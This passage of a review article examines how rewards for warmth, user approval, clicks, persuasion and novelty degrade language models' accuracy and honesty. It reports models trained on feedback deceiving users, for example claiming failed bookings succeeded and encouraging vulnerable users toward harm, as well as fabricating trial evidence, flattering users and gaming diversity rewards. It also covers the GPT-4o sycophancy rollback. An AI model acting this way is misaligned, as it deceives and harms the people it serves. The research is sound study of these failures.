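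The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, but Ibrahim and colleagues had found little damage on multiple-choice questions in their warm models and most of it in open answers. Shi and colleagues also trained only small models, with twice the learning rate and about five times as much exposure to conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. The heavier training may have caused more general forgetting, which would make any effect of tone harder to see.

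Their test of sycophancy differed too. It used questions about contested matters in philosophy, politics and language research, where a model can adopt the user's opinion without stating a falsehood. The original Llama model already sided with the user more than 96% of the time, so warmth training could barely raise that rate.

One result from the matched data does suggest that constant warmth reduces honesty. Shi and colleagues used the MASK test to check whether models under pressure contradict answers they give elsewhere. Honesty scores fell in all three models trained on uniformly warm replies, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With varied tone, scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. But on ShareGPT data, the warm models scored higher for honesty than those trained on the original replies, so the pattern is inconsistent.

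The new control therefore weakens the case that warmth causes the loss of accuracy in small models. It does not explain why warm training reduced the larger models' accuracy but cold training did not. A more direct test of the disagreement would be to train those larger models on the original replies and then give them the open questions from the first study.

### Rewarding empathy

Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a reward, using GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 messages from people describing emotional situations. A second language model scored each response for understanding of the person's perspective, warmth and how well it met the person's needs. The total reward also included a penalty for very long answers and a smaller term for general quality. The quality term included a judgement of accuracy, made without checking answers against a reference.

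After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and the MASK honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. The TruthfulQA score did not change, and the MedQA score rose by 2 points.

Few of the training messages would have called for a factual answer, so the drop on TriviaQA may show a habit spreading from one kind of prompt to another, a risk described in the section on theory. The evidence is thin, though. Shi and colleagues report one training run on one model, with no comparison run using a neutral reward. The fall in honesty amounts to seven or eight questions out of 125. TriviaQA answers also had to match the reference wording, so some of the lost points may be due to a change in phrasing.

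### Training for warmth and honesty

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest either rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The matched data with varied tone come close to the second idea, because they include firm corrections as well as emotional support. With this training, the share of opinion questions on which the Llama model did not side with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. This was the largest improvement from any of their fine-tuning methods, but the model still sided with the user on more than 90% of the questions.

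Varying the tone also made the models somewhat less warm than training them on a uniformly warm tone. Shi and colleagues scored the original models and both matched versions on six measures of empathy, and the uniformly warm version scored highest in 17 of the 18 comparisons across the three models. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) changed both sides of the training conversations, pairing blunt users with warm, calming replies. This made models warmer and reduced harmful compliance, but their only test of knowledge was MMLU, where scores fell modestly.

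Prompting experiments on newer models suggest that the conflict is partly avoidable. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations where a simulated user pressured them over five messages. It scored sycophancy separately from failures to properly acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances. Sycophancy included agreement with false claims, undeserved praise and one-sided advice.

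With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios and 5.5% of the emotional support scenarios. A prompt that put accuracy first cut the sycophancy failures to 7.4% but raised the support failures to 41.8%. With a third prompt, which asked for firm judgements and proportionate warmth, the model failed 24.9% of the sycophancy scenarios and 0.9% of the support scenarios. GPT-6-Astra showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% with the accuracy prompt and to 8.2% with the third prompt. The third prompt did not increase its support failures.

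Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. They did not train any models, but their results show that current models can often be supportive without giving in to the user, so a reward could reinforce this behaviour.

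## Training experiments on approval, clicks and votes

A reward for engagement depends on how the audience reacts, for example by clicking, buying, voting or giving a thumbs-up, whereas a reward for warmth depends on how an answer sounds. Training for engagement can therefore reinforce anything in the text that produces the reaction, including false claims. If an advertisement sells a plastic phone case by calling it leather, training rewards the false claim itself. In the covariance rule, S becomes the audience's reaction, and rewarding it lowers accuracy on any prompt where false answers please the audience more than true ones.

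### Headlines that attract readers

The earliest of these experiments trained small summarisation models to write headlines. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a scorer to distinguish headlines with many reader comments on a Chinese news site from plainer, machine-written ones, and used its score as a reward. Its judgements matched people's on 65% of test headlines, where guessing would achieve 50%. Rewarding the score too strongly led a model to write "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which the scorer rated 0.99996 out of 1. The final version avoided such nonsense because it was also trained to imitate human headlines, especially sensational ones. People judged 60.8% of its headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% for the model without the reward and 57.8% for the human-written headlines.

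Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, trained a headline-writing model on the sum of two rewards, one for sharing words with the newspaper's own headline and one for popularity, as predicted by a classifier trained on comment counts. Readers said they would click on this model's headline 63.1% of the time when the alternative came from a similar model without the popularity reward.

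Both teams measured faithfulness mainly by word overlap with the human headline, and this score fell by less than one point out of 100 in each study. In the second study, readers judged the two models' headlines about equally relevant to a summary of the article. Neither test measures whether a headline is true. For one article in the first study, the model without the reward wrote "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", and the rewarded model wrote "Will India become the next China?" The headlines suggest very different outlooks, but word overlap can't be used to determine which one fits the article.

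### Approval from simulated users

Thumbs-up ratings are attractive training data because users supply them for free, and OpenAI used them in the GPT-4o update (covered in a later section). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users, mostly played by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they were training. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so does not need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training until the reward stopped rising.

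| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking succeeded, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
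| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The booking task tests factual accuracy most clearly, because the model reported success even after receiving the error message. The task about risky choices is the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved worse after this training.

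In the therapy-style chats, the researchers then varied how susceptible the users were. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users were independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving well with everyone else. The theory predicts this because ideal training adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, and the user's description is part of the prompt. Sensible feedback from 98% of users therefore does little to protect the rest.

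Two safeguards worked poorly. The first mixed in data from public safety datasets, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats persisted even when this data made up 75% of the training set. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

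Standard tests also missed much of the damage. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy-style chats. To detect the damage, a developer would have to test the model on conversations like those used in training, including ones with susceptible users.

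### Sales, elections and social media

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience. Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people choosing between them.

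Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Each pair of figures in the table lists rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Messages flagged as deceptive before training | After training |
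|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3, 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4, 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2, 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4, 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8, 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but it was not closely related to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive.

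The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. Its election figures also combine results from different models. The rises in deception are relative, so the "188.6%" increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

GPT-4o flagged sales pitches that it judged to involve unfair or deceptive practices, in wording based on American consumer law. One flagged pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not give the material. For elections and social media, GPT-4o looked only for numbers that did not appear in the source. This catches a post that reports 80 deaths where the article said at least 78, but it also flags true figures from elsewhere and misses false claims without numbers.

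People agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for each of these three checks. Twenty examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure rates this low. If it wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone would exceed the 0.9% of Qwen's pitches that it flagged before training.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by a relative 18% on average. Invented numbers in election messages did not change on average, and on social media they increased in only one of the four training runs. The study had no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning itself.

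### Persuading a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check for false claims in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and each trial had a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three messages. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small term for correct formatting.

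GRPO training with a juror who started at 10% increased the average shift towards conviction from 49 to 86 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. One invented claim, in an 1804 murder trial, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night in question. Training with a juror who started at 50% produced fewer fabrications, perhaps because ordinary arguments were more often enough to persuade the juror.

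The tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror included misrepresentation and false information, but also some honest ones, such as appeals to logic, and the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest.

Some fabrications may have been mistakes, so Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true. Training made the models worse at recognising fabrications, even though the later ones were easier to spot. The researchers then added training in spotting fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this, but the reward still favoured false claims, and the models used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

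Subtracting points for each such tactic worked better and cut the number of tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The same Qwen model acted as the juror, identified the bad tactics and set the penalties, so anything it failed to notice would affect both the training and the results. This is less of a problem for fabrications, which can be checked against the fixed evidence, than for vaguer offences such as coercion.

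### Clicks from real people

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model that suggests new wording for advertisements. Meta trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text, treating the version with the higher click rate among real audiences as the preferred one. The training also included a KL penalty and a length penalty.

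In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who used AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those who used a model trained only to imitate good advertisements (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The standard error implies a range of roughly 1% to 13% for the relative gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the text was accurate, so the trial neither confirms nor contradicts the simulations. They saw the text become repetitive or irrelevant when training went on too long, which was partly why they chose an earlier version of the model. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. They know their products and could catch an invented feature, but they also profit from exaggeration.

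*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effort with Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for entertainment and company. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. With the other version, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored that version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% on its own reward model as a warning sign.

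Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward because user signals were too noisy. They also predicted whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They describe how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning as an open question.

### How realistic are simulated audiences?

Some evidence suggests that what appeals to simulated audiences also appeals to people. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its result with the simulated audience. But they saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check whether a feature was invented. The experiment therefore doesn't show that real customers would reward deception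 after receiving the product.

Simulated audiences may also have different tastes from real ones. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared 1.17 million answers from three online platforms with answers that language models wrote for different levels of engagement. When prompted for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real engagement depended more on emotion and expressive language, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. If models also favour added claims, evidence and reasoning when they judge answers, a simulated audience may encourage invented details more than a real one would. Real audiences could instead encourage emotional exaggeration, which a check for new numbers would miss.

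The personas can also be odd, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, whose biography was among those El and Zou used. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulations matter even if most real users behave differently, because the model learned to exploit a minority of 2% of users. This argument is persuasive where a few users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise them, but it leaves open how many such users exist.

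### Would long-term satisfaction reward accuracy?

People often rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. A traveller may thank an assistant for a booking and discover at the airport that it does not exist. A reward that included the traveller's later opinion would favour truthful answers. Song and colleagues similarly observe that clickbait attracts readers at first but eventually puts them off a website. Clicks on an advertisement also capture only an early reaction, and Meta used them partly because purchases, the real goal, are too rare to measure reliably.

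Waiting would help only if users were likely enough to discover errors. Suppose a false answer gets 0.3 points more than a true one at first, but loses 2 points in later ratings if the user discovers the error. The false answer still scores higher on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 15%. The traveller will almost certainly discover the missing booking, but someone who reads a wrong date in a biography will probably never notice. For the later rating to fall, the user must also blame the assistant, which is less likely when bad advice about health or money takes years to do harm.

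None of these experiments rewarded long-term satisfaction, so the case for it is still theoretical. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show a clear difference. They expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective, since a model would have more opportunities to influence the user. A long-term reward could also teach a model to be careful about accuracy only where users are likely to check.

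## Experiments on novelty in summaries and creative writing

Summarisation is a good test of what happens when developers reward original wording, because anyone can check a summary against its source text, whereas checking an advertisement requires facts about the product. Early neural summarisers copied much of their text from the source, so researchers looked for ways to make them rephrase it. They call a summary "extractive" if it copies and "abstractive" if it uses new words. As before, a summary is faithful if the source supports it.

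### How a false summary can score as more novel

The usual measure of novelty is the share of a summary's word sequences that do not appear in the source. Suppose the source is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate." Each summary below contains six three-word sequences.

| Summary | New sequences | Novelty | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the new bridge on Monday. | 0 | 0% | Yes |
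| The council backed the new bridge on Monday. | 3 | 50% | Yes |
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday. | 3 | 50% | No |
| The council backed the new bridge on Tuesday. | 4 | 67% | No |

The measure counts changes in wording regardless of meaning, so "backed" and "rejected" get the same score, and giving the wrong day scores higher.

In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) used this measure as a reward. They trained a summariser on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with 90% of the reward for overlap with a human-written summary and 10% for novelty:

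novelty reward = share of new three-word sequences × (length of summary / length of human summary)

The length ratio keeps the model from earning a high reward with a very short summary. It has no upper limit, so it also rewards extra length.

Adding the novelty reward to training on overlap raised the share of new sequences from 24.2% to 39.9%. The share in human-written summaries was about 72%. The main overlap score barely changed, falling from 41.0 to 40.6. Five people rated summaries of 100 articles for readability and relevance, but not for faithfulness, so the study does not show whether the reward made the summaries less accurate.

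In one of its examples, an article reported that Boston prosecutors had released a video of a shooting. Two older models copied that phrase, while the new model wrote that Boston police had released the video. This change is somewhat concerning, and it earns novelty points in the same way as "Tuesday" does above, but a single example cannot show how often this happened.

### Comparing systems at equal abstraction

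*FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences became more abstractive. To measure this trade-off, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made existing models rephrase more without retraining them. They multiplied the probability of a summary by a discount for each fragment it copied:

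discount = 2^(−L²/h²)

Here L is the number of consecutive copied words, and h sets the strength of the penalty. With h at 4, copying four words in a row halves the summary's probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. As the theory section explains, ideal training on a reward also multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor, so the experiment gives a rough idea of what a well-optimised novelty reward would do to these models.

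The researchers scored abstraction from 0% to 100% and had people judge the faithfulness of one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. A model trained on the CNN and Daily Mail articles started at 17.6% abstraction, with 91.2% of sentences faithful. Raising abstraction to 43.5% lowered that share to 87.0%, and raising it to 70.8% lowered it to 76.7%. Moderate rephrasing therefore reduced faithfulness only a little, and further rephrasing reduced it more. In one example, a zoo's panda cub made its debut on a live stream. Two moderately abstractive summaries got this right, but the most abstractive one described the live stream as showing the cub's birth that day.

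Accuracy depends on more than abstraction. The same kind of model trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles, produced faithful sentences only 45.3% of the time, at 80.8% abstraction. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results and estimated that, at 50% abstraction, the XSum model would be faithful 56.7% of the time and the CNN and Daily Mail model 84.4%. The training data probably explain much of this gap. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest. A model that imitates such summaries learns to add unsupported details, much as Llama 2 did in the FLAME pilot study.

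Dreyer and colleagues also propose a combined score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of abstraction. As the CNN and Daily Mail model's abstraction rose from 17.6% to 70.8%, its combined score rose from 66.7 to 74.7, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the 14.5-point drop in the share of faithful sentences.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested methods for making summaries more faithful. They compared models at equal levels of abstraction, because a method can appear to succeed just by making the model copy more. They sorted the training examples into four groups by how many of each summary's words came from the source, then trained a control model on each group. The four controls give a curve showing how faithful a model becomes from copying alone. A method improves the trade-off between faithfulness and abstraction only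 if its results lie above that curve.

The table shows results for headlines from Gigaword, a news collection. The last column gives the curve's height, estimated by drawing straight lines between the control models.

| System | Words taken from source | Faithful | Control at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation (drops examples the model finds very unlikely) | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
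| DAE (trains only on words that a checker accepts) | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE were both more faithful than ordinary training, but neither beat the control curve here. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE beat the curve and Loss Truncation did not. Ladhak and colleagues' selector beat it on both datasets. The selector takes one summary from each of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that a trained classifier labels faithful. These differences are small for a test on 200 articles per dataset, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding about copying.

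When the researchers used human judgements to choose among the same four candidates, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and they contained less copied text than headlines from ordinary training. The candidates nearly always included an accurate headline with fresh wording, so the conflict between accuracy and novelty came mostly from which candidate a system chose.

All these numbers come from older models. The later two studies used BART, which has about 400 million parameters, and Kryściński and colleagues used a still older design, so the percentages should not be applied to current assistants. But the novelty measure has the same flaw with any model, and systems still need to be compared at equal levels of abstraction.

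### Rewarding support from the source

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried the opposite intervention in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on XSum. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed the model's summary, meaning that the summary followed from the article, and they based the reward on this estimate. A KL penalty made up either 10% or 20% of the total reward. The version with the stronger penalty also sampled summaries less randomly, so the penalty may not explain every difference between the two.

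| Measure | Before | 10% penalty | 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |

Summaries became shorter and somewhat less abstractive, but much better supported by the articles. The average copied fragment remained about one word long, so the model did not start copying long passages. The summaries shared more words with the articles partly because they had fewer invented details, which tend to use words that the article does not contain. The study did not control for how abstractive the summaries were, so it cannot separate this effect from simple copying.

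To see how the model's summaries became better supported, Roit and colleagues examined 60 for which the classifier's label had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had left out a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Such changes make unsupported claims less likely but also make a summary less informative. The human ratings for salience suggest that the lost details mattered little in these one-sentence summaries, though such losses might matter more in a medical report. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, left out too much and wrote summaries half as long as the human ones.

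The classifier also accepted many summaries that people rejected, and training cannot remove errors that the classifier does not detect. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article did not give his job. He had held the post, so the statement was true, but the article did not support it.

Ye and colleagues addressed this weakness by using two imperfect metrics. One compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with those of the source, and the other checks entailment. The researchers applied both to the near-identical pairs of summaries described earlier, and kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary. This discarded between 27% and 37% of pairs, and they trained on the rest with DPO. (A later section discusses combining metrics within a single reward.)

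The table gives results on XSum. AlignScore, which was not used in training, is an automatic measure of consistency with the source. The last column shows how often ChatGPT preferred the trained model's summary to the earlier version's for overall quality.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Win rate against earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
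| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

The two newer models, though still small, started with much higher scores than the older ones and had less room to improve. They summarised from a prompt instead of imitating XSum's unreliable summaries, so the table does not show how much of their lead comes from better models. Discarding disputed pairs improved the score in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair. No people checked the results, and AlignScore tests entailment, as one of the training metrics does, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

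Three of the four models lost more comparisons than they won after becoming more consistent. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the preferred summaries contained more detail. RLHF on general human preferences made summaries of a set of Reddit posts less consistent, lowering AlignScore by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama. Yet ChatGPT preferred the RLHF summaries to those from Ye and colleagues' method about 60% of the time. Choosing a summariser by win rate would therefore have favoured the less faithful models.

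### Rewards for creativity and diversity

Other research rewards originality in open-ended writing, where there is usually no source to check. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO so that some preference pairs count for more than others. The weight of each pair depends on its preferred answer:

weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

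Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty compares the spread of meanings among the answer's words with the spread in those other answers. Surprise is high when another language model assigns the answer a low probability, and quality is a reward model's score. The λs set the importance of each term. None of these terms measures whether an answer is true, and the surprise term could favour falsehoods, since a well-informed model will often assign a false statement a lower probability than a true one.

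Researchers trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 42,058 pairs of human answers to creativity tests. The models' outputs became more novel, diverse and surprising, reportedly with little loss of quality. But the quality score came from a reward model trained on the same creativity ratings, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. The tests included inventing scientific hypotheses, which the researchers scored for originality and for quality by this same measure, but not for plausibility.

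Ismayilzada and colleagues also used NoveltyBench, whose "factual knowledge" category includes requests such as naming a capital city in Africa. The benchmark does not test accuracy. It counts how many different answers a model gives and uses a reward model to judge their usefulness, so "Lagos", which is no longer Nigeria's capital, would count as a new answer. The researchers did not report whether the answers were correct. They noticed more unsafe and toxic responses, even to prompts that did not invite them, although this may have come from training data that included ideas for revenge and sabotage.

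In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rewards for quality and diversity instead of adding them. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of zero, so it earns no reward however unusual it is.

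A 4-billion-parameter model trained for correctness alone solved 23.4% of problems from four competition sets on a single attempt. Also rewarding diversity of meaning raised this to 26.9%, which the researchers attribute to wider exploration during training. When they instead measured diversity by counting four-word sequences absent from the other answers, accuracy fell to 22.5%, even though wrong answers earned nothing. The model had learned to earn the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

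Outside mathematics, a reward model scored quality, which gives weaker protection against rewarding wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight answers name Paris as the capital of France and one names Lyon. Each "Paris" differs from one of the seven other answers, so its diversity is 0.14, while "Lyon" differs from all seven and has a diversity of 1. If the reward model gives "Paris" a quality of 1 and "Lyon" 0.3, the wrong answer earns more than twice as much as each correct one. The training prompts were a random sample of real chat requests, so some of them probably had only one right answer.

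Li and colleagues did not test for this. Their benchmarks outside mathematics measure preference, creative writing and variety, and none is a set of factual questions. One of their examples shows why such a test would be useful. When asked four times for a single shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" each time. The trained model named three different shops and added claims about warranties, materials and website features, which the researchers did not check. The quality reward may have encouraged these claims, rather than the diversity reward. The example includes no answers from a model trained on quality alone, so it cannot be used to separate the two effects. Developers could handle fact-based prompts separately, as Lin and colleagues did in FLAME, and remove the diversity reward where only one answer is right.

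## What deployed systems show

Most of the experiments described so far changed one reward at a time in a fairly small model. Companies usually change many things at once in a large model and publish little about any of them, so it is hard to learn from deployed systems what causes these failures. Deployed systems are more useful for learning whether the failures happen in practice and whether companies' pre-launch tests catch them.

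### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The company explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, but the model became overly flattering and agreeable. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

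By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

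OpenAI normally tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

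A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss such a failure. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, the existing rewards favour the honest one by 0.3 points, and the coefficient of the KL penalty is 0.1. Ideal training then makes the honest answer about 20 times as likely as the flattering one. Three changes each shift the rewards by 0.12 points towards the flattering answer. With any one of them, the honest answer is still six times as likely, and with any two it is nearly twice as likely. With all three, the flattering answer is nearly twice as likely as the honest one. A developer who measured how often the model flattered would notice the effect of a single change, but one who checked only which answer was more likely would see no problem until all three were combined.

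### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update's training had begun to reward, so a favourable result was likely even if the answers had not improved.

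The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the model because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

A rise in factual errors might not have stopped the launch either, because the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress over time.

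OpenAI has not published a training run that leaves out only the thumbs-based reward, or a count of factual errors in the withdrawn version. The case is therefore a well-documented failure of sycophancy with several probable causes, but it offers only suggestive evidence about accuracy. A model that calls a reckless plan brilliant may not be making a claim that a fact-checker could test. A model that validates users' doubts will probably endorse some false beliefs too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many. The company's explanation is at least plausible, since Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training on simulated feedback.

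In April 2026, Anthropic traced a drop in the coding quality of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to an instruction limiting response length. The instruction, added on 16 April, limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers later used a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The case is weak evidence about factual accuracy because it involved a prompt instead of a reward and affected coding quality. Isolating the effect of a reward in the same way would take much more computation, because each comparison would need another training run.

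### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said that it would:

- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- improve its offline tests and user trials, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published behaviour guidelines
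- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The sycophancy tests appeared within months. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o in service at the time, so they don't measure how sycophantic the withdrawn update was. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, some of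 the improvement may come from the model learning to write responses that this grader scores well.

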